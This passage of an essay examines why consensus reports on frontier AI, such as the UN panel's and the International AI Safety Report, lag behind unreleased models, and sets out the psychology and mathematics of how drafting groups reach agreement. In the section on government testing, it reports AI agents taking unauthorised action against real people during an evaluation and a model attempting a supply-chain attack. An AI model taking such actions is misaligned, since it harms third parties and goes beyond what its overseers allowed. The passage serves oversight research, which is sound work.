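The UN panel is more mixed, with members from industry as well as academia. Seven of its 40 members hold posts at companies, according to the biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members*. Joëlle Barral leads AI research and healthcare innovation at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya. The other four work at Salesforce, the Russian bank Sberbank, Multiverse Computing and CoastGIS. A few of the academics have their own firms, and Jian Wang, who directs a Chinese research laboratory, founded Alibaba Cloud.

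But no member of the UN panel comes from OpenAI or Anthropic, and a job at a developer does not guarantee access to its next model. Someone who leads a developer's health research may never see that model's test results. Of the seven biographies, only Nickel's mentions work on frontier AI. Like Bengio, panel members Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf worked on the safety report, both as senior advisers.

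### What outsiders miss

Private companies produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025, according to the United Nations panel's July report. The panel found that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models. The law requires some disclosures, but government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. The panel contrasted this with medicines and aircraft, where independent assessment is standard.

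Companies usually use a new model internally before they sell it. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, write that Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities*, reported on 26 March that an accidental data leak had revealed the model before the announcement. If time horizons double every 131 days, they grow by about 25% in six weeks, which adds little to a report's lag compared with the other delays.

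A model that is never released is a bigger problem, because no release date ends the delay. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal "Model 2" that it had no plans to release. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), it appears to be more powerful than Mythos, though the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. Staff use it heavily for coding and for generating data. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to sell.

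By November the gap seems to have grown. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who described unreleased models at both companies as far more powerful than the public ones. These accounts are not measurements, but some public evidence supports them. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been unsolved for more than 150 years.

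People at both companies are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If they do, public test results will no longer reflect the most capable models, and nobody outside the companies will be able to tell how far behind those results are.

Drafters' lack of access to the newest systems matters more for some risks than for others. A criminal cannot commit fraud with a model that only a company's staff can use, so a chapter on fraud loses little by covering only public models. A chapter on loss of control loses much more. For example, Mills attributes the Hugging Face breach to unreleased models, which no drafter could have examined beforehand.

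Outsiders can also underestimate a model they do have access to, because they test it with the wrong settings. One important setting is the budget of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, varied this budget on a set of hacking tasks. Raising it from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the best models' 80% time horizon from about two hours to 14. AISI had earlier estimated, using the smaller budget, that this horizon doubled every 4.7 months. At that rate, a sevenfold increase would take about 13 months.

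The error also grows over time, because newer models make better use of a large budget. For models released over the previous year, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper with the large budget than with the small one. No model completed a simulated network attack, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens. A university team with less money would have stopped sooner and recorded a failure. The budget matters less where a model can't check its own work. On a set of health questions, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget.

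Developers have other advantages when they test, such as better supporting software and data they do not share. Some also withhold abilities from ordinary customers. When OpenAI announced a broad release of its Astra model in September, it said only trusted testers would get the strongest cybersecurity features at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A researcher with a normal account would have tested a restricted version.

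Even with full access, drafters would lack good measurements, because developers no longer have them. Axios reported that Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, found that the company had based its judgement of the model's capability mainly on a survey of 16 employees. A drafter inside Anthropic would have known that a stronger model existed and what colleagues thought of it, but would not have had a reliable number to put in a report.

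### Facts that only one member knows

Appointing a few people from the developers helps only if what they know gets into the discussion, and psychologists have found that groups are bad at bringing out what only a few members know.

The classic experiment is by Garold Stasser and William Titus, in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985). Groups of four students chose between three fictional candidates for student president, one of whom was the best on the full set of facts. When every member had read all the facts, 83% of groups chose that candidate. In other groups, the researchers divided the favourable facts about the best candidate so that each member saw only a few. Together, the members of each group still had all the facts, but fewer than a quarter of these groups chose the best candidate. Psychologists call this way of dividing information a hidden profile.

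Part of the explanation is arithmetic. If each person who knows a fact has a chance p of mentioning it, and k people know it, the chance that it comes up at all is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each member of a 40-person panel independently has a 5% chance of raising any fact they know, a fact that everybody knows has an 87% chance of coming up, compared with 5% for a fact that only the member from Google DeepMind knows.

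In a 2012 meta-analysis of 65 such studies, Lu, Yuan and McLeod found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had full information. Groups that shared more of what only one member knew made better decisions. But other experiments suggest that almost half of all groups would miss the best answer even if members exchanged everything relevant, because people judge new facts by their initial preference.

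These are mostly short laboratory discussions of a problem with a known right answer. A real panel has months, written drafts and specialists assigned to each subject, so it probably does better than the students did. But the students were allowed to say everything they knew. A confidentiality agreement bars a panel member from sharing the facts it covers, so p is zero for those facts however long the meeting lasts.

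Confidentiality also makes silence hard to interpret. Suppose a draft contains the sentence "current systems cannot do this", and a member who works for an AI developer does not object. The others may take this as confirmation from someone who would know, when the member simply cannot comment. The member could object without giving a reason, but colleagues who need a citation can do little with that, and the objection might itself count as a leak. A careful employee may therefore avoid the subject.

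Better discussion techniques can't bring out information that a contract forbids committee members to share. In the experiments in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups in which someone played devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, though they also had more personal conflict. Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012) argue in *How to achieve synergy in group decision making* that groups need to discuss and process information more intensively and with less bias. Both are good advice for a committee whose members are free to share what they know. Otherwise, someone has to change the contract or find another way to get the information to the committee.

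### Government evaluators

Government testing is the most developed of those routes. AISI had evaluated over 30 models by December 2025, two years after it was founded, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The pre-release tests listed on its *Blog* include those of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both conducted with its American counterpart, and one of an early version of Claude Opus 4.5.

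That counterpart is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST. NIST's May 2026 notice, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, reported more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that had not been released. Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or no safeguards so that testers can see what the models can do when they do not refuse. The notice announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

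Some people in government have seen unreleased models, but they do not write the consensus reports, and for two years AISI mainly shared its results within government and with the companies. The UK published its first public overview, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, on 18 December 2025 (UK government, *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, 2025), 17 days after the evidence cut-off for Bengio's second edition. AISI had published its test of o1 on 18 December 2024, 13 days after writing ended on the first edition.

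These near misses are odd, because AISI also helps to run the safety report. Bengio and colleagues list 14 people in the secretariat, nine from AISI and five from Mila, the institute Bengio founded in Montreal. AISI could have published its results a few weeks earlier, or the writers could have left a gap for them in one chapter, with almost no loss of rigour either way.

It might not have made the report's numbers more current, however. The headline finding in AISI's overview was that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months, a slower rate than in Bengio's October update. Trends averaged over two years of testing can also lag, even when the testers had early access to every model.

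American test results are harder to share. CAISI's agreements support testing in classified environments, and officials from across government take part. The United States seems very unlikely to give such results to a UN panel with members from China and Russia. Even if it did, the panel could not publish them, so readers would have to accept its conclusions without seeing the evidence.

METR has tried to get around this. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes how, in those two months, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning that models write before they answer. METR sent each company a private report, and the companies then approved which non-public evidence it could use, according to METR's thread, which backlist reposted as *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR added that, except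 where it noted otherwise, none of the information the companies redacted was important to its conclusions.

A consensus committee could borrow that last step. Before publication, it could ask a few evaluators with access to unreleased models to read the chapter on capabilities and state whether anything they knew contradicted it. The statement would take one line, reveal no secrets and cause no delay if the evaluators read the draft alongside the other reviewers. Readers could not verify the statement, but they would know that someone with access had checked the chapter. However, an evaluator's refusal to sign could suggest that unreleased models contradict the chapter, so developers might forbid the exercise in their access agreements.

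Developers mostly choose whether to give outside testers access to their models. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but it acknowledges in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens. A tester that embarrasses a developer may worry about losing access to its next model. METR also evaluates some models without company involvement, such as DeepSeek's, which anyone can download. Such testing is independent of the developer, but the models are further from the frontier. AISI found that recent downloadable models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

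Testing unreleased models is also dangerous, which is a good argument for leaving it to specialists. During what AISI described as a routine cybersecurity evaluation in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI later examined why one model, Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on). AISI has since changed its security. Forty part-time panel members, each at a different university or office, would be much less able to contain such a model.

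### Experts from industry

*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) sought to use industry's knowledge without giving industry control. It proposed that a core committee of 15 to 20 experts draft the annual report, excluding anyone who currently worked for a company or a government or earned significant consulting fees from one. Four working groups, each also of 15 to 20 people, would supply the material, and each could include up to three experts with ties to industry or civil society. Representatives of AI companies would sit on a separate advisory council, which would meet at least three times a year and comment on drafts.

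Morse and colleagues reasoned that industry staff have better information than anyone else about what AI can do, and may share it more readily at regular meetings than in response to unexpected requests. The UN General Assembly chose a simpler design with a single 40-member panel.

| Group | Size | Industry ties |
|---|---|---|
| Writers of the 2026 safety report | 33 | none at an AI developer |
| UN panel | 40 | 7 with company posts |
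| Oxford proposal, core committee | 15 to 20 | none allowed |
| Oxford proposal, each working group | 15 to 20 | up to 3, including civil society |

Company staff make up 17.5% of the UN panel, about the same share as the Oxford proposal would have allowed in a working group (15 to 20%). At the UN, however, they belong to the body that agrees the final text, so they have a better chance of correcting an outdated sentence, and also of softening one that would hurt their employer.

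An early draft of the UN panel's terms required members to disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality. Disclosure helps readers spot possible bias, but it does not free a member from a confidentiality agreement. A committee that appoints someone from a developer should ask the company beforehand, in writing, what that person may reveal. Permission to confirm that a stronger model exists and to give its scores on a few named tests would help the committee more than several extra seats would.

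The Oxford rules would admit former employees. They may speak more freely, but their knowledge of specific models soon goes out of date, since someone who left a company a year ago knows the unreleased models of a year ago. The proposal's definition of a tie mentions employment and consulting fees but not shares. Now that Anthropic has gone public, a former employee who kept shares may have more money at stake than a current consultant.

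Secondments, in which people work elsewhere for a fixed period, have a similar weakness if those people expect to go back. The United Nations panel suggests them as a way to build technical skill among regulators. Evaluators can also recruit from industry, as AISI did when it hired leaders from DeepMind within months of its founding. Such recruits know how to get the best performance out of any model, including how large a budget it needs and which tools help, and this skill stays useful for longer than knowledge of one model. Much of it is ordinary professional skill that they can use without breaking a contract, and it would help a drafting team recognise a test that had stopped too early.

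### What companies disclose about themselves

Several lawmakers have begun to require some disclosure. Maheshwari and colleagues list laws in California and New York among the legal frameworks relevant to the internal use of models. California's law requires large developers to send the state's emergency office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries are not public, so they don't reach the people who write reports for all governments.

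Anthropic's public risk reports go further in some respects. Without the August edition, outsiders might not have heard of Model 2. That edition came out on 14 August 2026 and covered events up to 15 July, so its latest evidence was 30 days old at release, about the same as the UN panel's. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, wrote that this delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now felt like quite a while.

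Outside checks on these documents are limited. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's policy requires an independent review only when the model is both "highly capable", which is a very high bar, and the subject of a report that Anthropic itself considers significantly redacted. In April 2026 Anthropic also authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. The trust had not requested a review of the August report, according to thezvi.

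That report also shows why a company's word is not enough. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on 133 million chats with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). In August, Anthropic lowered a safety rating it had given itself in February. A committee that had cited the February rating would have repeated a mistake that only Anthropic could have found.

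In late 2026 developers began to publish more about their own use of AI. OpenAI and Google released figures on how well their models complete their own staff's work, which Naam uses to argue that benchmarks overstate AI capability. OpenAI also published data on how well its models predict text, in a post that proposed industry-wide limits on AI development. Such figures are valuable because no outsider could produce them, and they can appear within weeks. But each company chooses the tasks, how to define success and when to publish.

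Companies may understate their models' capabilities as well as exaggerate them, so drafters cannot correct for bias by taking a fixed amount off every company figure. Axios wrote in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were both trying to convince investors that their businesses were growing fast while assuring governments that their models did not pose unacceptable risks. The first aim gives them a reason to make impressive claims about capability, and the second may give them a reason to make modest ones, at least about hacking or biology. Warnings about danger can also advertise a model by making it sound powerful.

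Legal requirements would reduce the dependence on goodwill, but developers might game them. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) quotes Siméon Campos, the founder of an AI start-up, who expects that laboratories could try to "game" any benchmarks that regulation relied on. A narrower rule, which would be harder to game, could require developers to disclose within a month or so that they are using a model internally that beats their best public one, along with its results on a few standard tests and the token budget used. Developers could still try to game the scores, but it would be much harder to misrepresent whether the model exists. Knowing that it exists would be enough for drafters to stop writing "the most capable systems" when they mean the most capable ones on sale.

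## How the search for agreement weakens the text

A drafting group may publish a weaker claim about a new AI model than most of its members would make alone, because some rules for combining judgements favour weak claims. This can happen even when every member has read the same evidence and wants only to describe the model accurately, with no concern for reputation.

### When everyone has a veto

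Each reviewer will accept claims up to a certain strength. If all of them must agree, a claim can be no stronger than the most reluctant reviewer will accept.

Suppose that the reviewers' limits are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale. One reviewer accepts a claim of strength x with probability 1 − x/10, so n reviewers all accept it with probability (1 − x/10)^n. Integrating that probability from 0 to 10 gives the expected strength of the text:

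10/(n + 1)

The result falls from 5 with one reviewer to 2 with four and 1 with nine, because a larger group is more likely to include somebody who is very hard to convince. The reviewers have not become more cautious, since the median limit stays at 5 throughout.

If only k of the n reviewers have to agree, the expected strength is 10 × (n − k + 1)/(n + 1).

| Reviewers who must accept the text | Group of 9 | Group of 40 |
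|---|---|---|
| All | 1.0 | 0.24 |
| All but one | 2.0 | 0.49 |
| Two thirds | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| More than half | 5.0 | 4.9 |

Letting a single member stand aside doubles the expected strength of the text in a group of any size. A right to record an objection can therefore strengthen the main text even if nobody reads the objection, because members who can record their objections have less reason to block a sentence.

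By the same reasoning, the loss can be measured as a delay. Suppose nine reviewers must agree on the AI time horizon a report gives, and the highest figure each would accept is equally likely to fall anywhere between one hour and four, measured in doublings. The middle of that range is two hours, but the highest figure all nine would accept is typically about 70 minutes. If horizons double every 131 days, the difference equals 105 days of progress, which is longer than the 64 days between the evidence cut-off and publication of the 2026 safety report.

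These numbers depend on how far apart the reviewers are. If their limits all lie between 4 and 6, nine reviewers will agree on a text of strength 4.2, so little is lost. Real reviewers also persuade each other. Some refuse claims that are too weak, so there may be no wording that everyone accepts, and the group then has to drop the subject or write a range. If each member of a group of n members insists that the range include their own view, its expected width is 10 × (n − 1)/(n + 1), which is 8 out of 10 for a group of nine.

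In 2007, the IPCC projected that sea levels would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The scientists drafting the report could not agree on how much faster-flowing ice from Greenland and Antarctica would add, so they left that contribution out of the range. They stated the omission openly, but *The Limits of Consensus*, a paper published that year by Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues, argued that policymakers also needed to hear about the more extreme possibilities that a consensus may exclude.

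### When the group takes an average

A group can avoid vetoes by averaging its members' estimates, but the result may still be too weak. Suppose two experts start out thinking there is a 50% chance that AI can find serious flaws in a certain kind of software. One then sees laboratory tests and the other sees reports of real attacks. Each moves to 70%, so their average is 70%, yet anyone who had seen both sets of evidence would be more confident than that. A probability of 70% means odds of 7 to 3. When the experts start from even odds and their evidence is independent, their odds multiply:

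(7/3) × (7/3) = 49/9

Odds of 49 to 9 equal a probability of about 84%. By averaging, the group ignores that two separate pieces of evidence point the same way.

Forecasters correct for this by extremising, which means moving the average closer to 0% or 100%. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes two causes. Random errors near the ends of the scale pull the mean towards 50%, because somebody whose best estimate is 95% can err a long way downwards but only five points upwards. Each forecaster also moves their estimate towards 50% to allow for what they don't know, even though the group as a whole may know it. Taking the median removes the first distortion but not the second.

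Whether to extremise depends on how much evidence the experts share. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, use the example of a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. If someone draws a coin, flips it and gets heads, an observer should put the chance that it has two heads at 2/3. If two observers saw the same flip, the right combined answer is still 2/3. If they saw separate flips of that coin, both landing on heads, it is 4/5. Both observers report 2/3 in either case, so nobody can tell from their reports alone which combined answer is right.

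One can write the correction as an exponent d on the average odds. With the two experts at 70%, d = 1 leaves the answer at 70%, d = 1.5 raises it to 78% and d = 2 raises it to 84%. The right exponent is 1 if their evidence is identical and 2 if it is independent. In a big group, choosing the wrong exponent can produce an enormous error. Forty panel members who all say 70% after reading the same chart provide only one piece of evidence, but treating them as independent would give odds of more than 500 trillion to one.

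Satopää and colleagues expect the right correction to grow with the number, expertise and diversity of the forecasters, and to shrink when the forecasters work together or share sources. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) similarly concludes that an average of close colleagues' forecasts needs little extremising, while an average of forecasts from widely different sources needs much more.

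The correction can also go in the wrong direction. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* (2016) gives the rule of pushing the average away from the starting probability, which is more precise than the common description of extremising as a push towards 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer. Suppose that two experts begin at 20% and independent evidence moves each of them to 40%. The combined evidence supports 64%, but a push towards the nearer end would lower the answer below 40%. Sometimes an average is already too extreme, and *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) examines when forecasters should make it less so.

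Most people who write about frontier AI read the same few benchmarks and company announcements, so a committee's average on AI capability probably needs little correction. A correction is easier to justify when a biologist, a bank's security team and a government tester reach similar views from their own work. By contrast, the American agencies that agreed about Iraq's mobile weapons laboratories in 2002 relied mainly on the same defector. Before a committee treats agreement as extra evidence, it should ask each member which sources changed their mind. If the sources differ, the members can read each other's evidence and revise their estimates, which is safer than guessing how large a correction to make.

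### Who decides in practice

The International AI Safety Report gives no reviewer a veto. Under the procedures the UK government published in February 2024, Bengio had the final say on the scope, the writers and the wording. Members of the national advisory panel who still disagreed could have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

One panel member, Ireland's nominee Ciarán Seoighe, used the right to dissent in the interim version of May 2024. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) records that he found the general tone "excessively negative". He feared that readers would think the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and he asked for more on social effects and human rights. With a veto, he could have made the whole panel soften its language, but he had none, and Bengio kept the tone and printed the objection.

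Neither of the two full editions lists a section of differing views in its contents, although a notice that the UK government updated in July 2025 still offered the option. The panel may have been satisfied, the writers may have softened the text until nobody objected, or members may not have wanted to disagree in public. An outsider cannot tell which, so the search for agreement may have affected the text despite the chair's formal power.

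The UN panel's rule is less clear. The United Nations describes its July 2026 report as "a broad consensus among its members" and does not expect any member to endorse every point. No single member can therefore veto a statement, but the panel has not published how many members must agree for a consensus to count as broad. The expected strength in the veto model is 1.2 if 36 of the 40 members must agree, and 3.4 if 27 must agree.

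Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel smoothed over its differences when its mandate was to document them. They want the panel to publish its threshold for consensus and explain how it handles minority views. Their request is reasonable, and the panel could meet it in a paragraph without identifying anyone.

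The IPCC comes closest to the veto model. Governments approve its summaries line by line and try to reach consensus, though the rules let them record differing views if they can't agree. For 195 member governments, the formula gives an expected strength of 0.05, an almost empty text. Yet in August 2021 those governments approved a summary that called human influence on warming "unequivocal".

The IPCC's consensus model for climate reports fails when applied to AI. Decades of climate research had narrowed the range of defensible opinion, governments often negotiate in blocs, and the scientists can reject wording that contradicts their chapters. These conditions make it hard for a government to weaken a well-supported sentence, but it may still get material removed. In April 2014, for example, governments took charts of emissions by countries' income group out of an IPCC summary, and the information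 survived only in the longer documents. A veto would probably do more damage to a report on AI, because experts in that field have had much less time to narrow their differences.

An American intelligence agency that still disagrees with an estimate after the joint review can include its dissent under its own name. The majority therefore doesn't have to weaken the text to satisfy a cautious minority. But the text can also end up too strong, as in the 2002 estimate on Iraq, which put the dissenting views in text boxes and left the majority's judgements in place.

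| Body | Who settles the wording | What happens to remaining disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | the chair, with advice from the national panel | panel members may have it noted |
| UN panel | its 40 members, by "broad consensus" | members need not endorse every point |
| IPCC summaries | governments, line by line with the scientists | governments may have it recorded |
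| National Intelligence Estimates | the agencies | agencies may print dissents under their own names |

### "Anything from slow to extremely rapid"

In the first full safety report, which the UK government published in January 2025, Bengio's team wrote that progress in the coming months and years could be "anything from slow to extremely rapid". Only a halt or decline in progress could have proved this forecast wrong. It looks like the range a group writes when every member insists on including their own view.

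The experts did disagree, however. The team explained that some expected more computing power and data to overcome AI's remaining weaknesses, while others thought the systems relied partly on memorised patterns and needed new ideas. Surveys of researchers also show great uncertainty. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that researchers' median date for highly general AI moved from 2061, in a study published in 2018, to 2047, in a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues. The combined answers to the 2023 survey also gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2027, twenty years before the median date.

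The range therefore accurately described the experts' views, but it left out how many experts held each one. It would have been just as accurate if 95 of the 96 contributors had expected rapid progress and one had expected a slowdown. The interim version was slightly more informative. In it, Bengio reported that some experts considered a slowdown "by far most likely" while others thought extremely rapid progress possible or likely, so readers could see that there were two groups and how sure one of them was.

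Nobody can score a range without probabilities once the outcome is known, so the group cannot learn whose judgement to trust next time. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains a common scoring method, in which a forecaster's score is the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Someone who gave it 50% scores −0.69, and someone who gave it 10% scores −2.3.

Progress has since been closer to the faster end of the range. The longest measured time horizon rose more than a hundredfold, from 18 minutes in autumn 2024 to about a working week in November 2026, although METR changed its tasks during that period. The sceptics weren't necessarily unreasonable in 2024, but the wording was a problem because an official who preferred to plan for slow progress could cite the report in support.

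Bengio went further than the group, which had not told readers which way the evidence pointed. In his note about o3 at the front of the same volume, he wrote that the pace of advances "may remain high or even accelerate". He was writing alone, but also after the deadline and with new evidence, so the difference does not come only from the need for agreement.

Later texts were better. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues kept a wide range of possibilities for 2030, but they gave a reason for each and added that current trends were consistent with continued improvement. The UN panel's July report includes a range that officials can use in a calculation. It cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, which means it grows by a factor of 3.3 to 8 in a year.

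The January 2025 team could have used a short questionnaire to ask all 96 contributors for the probability of each of its three outcomes, then published the distribution of their answers without requiring them to agree. Since the contributors had read much the same research, the median would have needed little extremising (adjustment towards 0% or 100%).

### Whether readers notice dissents

The October 2002 estimate on Iraq is unusually well documented because investigators and reporters later asked who had read what. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed with the other agencies about Iraq's nuclear programme and explained why in a box in the opening summary. The bureau also called reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious", but that sentence came much later, in a passage mainly about aluminium tubes.

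President Bush repeated the uranium claim in his State of the Union address in January 2003. That July, White House officials told reporters that neither Bush nor his national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, had read the whole estimate. In 2004 the *Washington Post* reported, citing congressional aides, that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read past the estimate's five-page summary.

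Members of the public were even less likely to notice the dissents. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that the unclassified version, published the same month, left out the names of the agencies that disagreed. It also left out an Air Force dissent about drones entirely. Readers needed the names because, as the committee noted, the dissenting agencies were widely regarded as the main experts on those subjects.

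Dissents can influence readers who find them. Bob Graham, who chaired the committee in 2002, read the estimate, later wrote of its vigorous dissents, and voted against the war. But many members who could have read the State Department's boxed dissent in the summary voted for the war. Graham may have had other reasons for his vote, and one case cannot show how much a dissent changes minds, but it suggests that few readers will look for an objection in an annex and that whoever writes the short version may remove it.

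The interim AI safety report handles dissent badly. Seoighe's objections are on page 86, just before the glossary, and the executive summary mentions only that the experts disagreed on several questions. A dissent about a capability would be more useful next to the sentence it disputes, with the number of people who hold it and their reason. The same note should appear in the summary, the press release and any translation.

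### What the alternatives cost

Morse and colleagues' Oxford proposal for the UN panel would have let governments amend the experts' annual report only by a two-thirds majority. In a council of 40 states, 27 would have had to agree to weaken a sentence. A single state could have added a footnote of dissent but could not have changed the text. But 14 states could still have blocked approval of the report, and 27 could have rewritten a sound finding they disliked.

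Under the proposal, working groups could approve their reports by a two-thirds vote, but the core committee of experts would have needed consensus on the annual report and was expected to include every credible position. Requiring consensus favours weak claims, and including every credible position favours wide ranges. A simple remedy would be to let the committee use the two-thirds rule too and print the vote on disputed findings.

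Giving one named person responsibility for the text is faster and usually clearer, but it makes the text depend on that person's judgement. Bengio's note included an o3 mathematics score from OpenAI that now looks weaker than it did. Governments that distrust a chair can also dismiss a personal statement more easily than a joint one. The first full safety report is an odd mixture of the two arrangements, since Bengio has ultimate responsibility for it but it carries a disclaimer that it does not represent his views.

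Governments wanted consensus reports partly to have common ground in negotiations, and every printed disagreement reduces it. A state that dislikes a finding can cite the dissent as proof that the science is unsettled, even if 38 of 40 experts support the finding. Around 1960, American estimates of Soviet missile numbers included rival figures from different agencies, and politicians who warned of a "missile gap" favoured the high ones. The Army and Navy figures were much lower and closer to the truth, though still too high.

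Vague agreement does not prevent selective quotation either. One minister can quote "slow" from the January 2025 forecast and another "extremely rapid", both accurately. If the sentence had included the number of experts behind each view, either minister would have had to leave the number out, and anyone with the report could have pointed out the omission.

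## Reluctance to sound alarmist

Even an author who needs nobody's agreement may tone down a startling finding for fear of looking foolish. Researchers have studied this most closely in climate science, where sceptics have long accused scientists of exaggerating and enough time has passed to compare early projections with what happened.

In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues proposed that scientists who write assessments tend to err "on the side of least drama". They claimed that scientists demand more proof for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one, whereas ordinary caution would apply equally to high and low estimates.

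### Why scientists might understate a danger

Professional culture explains part of this reluctance. Scientists admire restraint and detachment, and a dramatic result provokes emotions that feel out of place in their work. They also depend on their reputation among colleagues, who distrust anyone who seems excitable. Political attacks also encourage this reluctance, but Brysse and colleagues doubted that politics was the main cause. They pointed to a dispute in which no industry or party had a stake. In the 1980s, many geologists resisted the idea that a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs, partly because it seemed too spectacular.

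The other part concerns penalties. Suppose that a danger is real with probability p, that a false alarm costs F and that a missed danger costs M. A warning then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and silence has an expected cost of p × M. Warning is the cheaper choice when

p > F/(F + M)

If a false alarm and a miss are equally bad, it makes sense to warn of any danger with a probability above 50%. Someone who wants to be 95% sure before speaking is acting as if a false alarm were 19 times as bad as a miss. That may be about right for a scientist's career, since few people lose their reputation by warning too little. But if a miss would be four times as bad as a false alarm for a coastal city, its mayor should want to hear about any danger with a probability above 20%. The mayor therefore needs warnings about dangers with a probability between 20% and 95%, which the scientist would rather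 not give.

### The sea-level case

The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from sea level. In 2001 the IPCC projected a rise of less than 2 millimetres a year, but the measured rise from 1993 to 2006 was 3.3 millimetres a year. Its projections also left out the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release, although permafrost holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere. Temperatures, however, rose roughly as projected, and the IPCC's view of hurricanes was close to that of a later expert group. Its first report, in 1990, overestimated both warming and sea-level rise.

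Brysse and colleagues also interviewed scientists, including Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole. He said that authors' best guesses for many climate scenarios had been worse than what they published. This is more direct evidence than a low projection because it compares what people wrote with what they believed, but it comes from only one person describing his colleagues.

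The climate scientist James Hansen had made a similar complaint earlier. In a court case about car emissions, a lawyer asked him to name a glaciologist who would publicly agree that the sea was likely to rise by more than a metre this century. He could not name one on the spot, although he knew from private conversations that many were deeply worried. In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise*, Hansen (2007) blamed a pressure to be conservative. He argued that journals accept papers more easily when they are full of caveats, and that researchers who play down dangers seem to do better at winning grants, though he admitted that he could not prove any of this.

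Hansen's main example was the IPCC's 2007 range of 18 to 59 centimetres for sea level rise, which left out faster-flowing ice. The IPCC assumed that the ice would keep flowing at about its recent rate. It could have used the existing ice models with a warning about their faults, presented several rough estimates side by side, or labelled its range a probable minimum. Richard Alley, one of the lead authors, said they had dug in their heels because they did not know enough to give an answer. Hansen accepted that the IPCC had to be careful, but objected that exact figures for part of the problem had led the public to expect a moderate rise. He wanted the US National Academy of Sciences to publish a separate study in plain language.

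Hansen offered an illustration of his own. If the ice sheets add 1 centimetre in the decade from 2005 and twice as much in each following decade, then after n decades they will have added

2^n − 1 centimetres

James Hansen's 2007 paper "Scientific reticence and sea level rise" gives an example in which ice sheets add 1 centimetre to sea level between 2005 and 2015, and the amount doubles each decade. The total rise would be 31 centimetres by 2055 and 511 by 2095. About 94% of it comes in the last four decades, so measurements up to now can hardly confirm or refute the projection. Hansen conceded that he could not prove the ten-year doubling. A cautious committee had good reason to leave such a figure out, but the same reasoning would keep it from reporting any exponential process until that process was well advanced.

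### Objections and later tests

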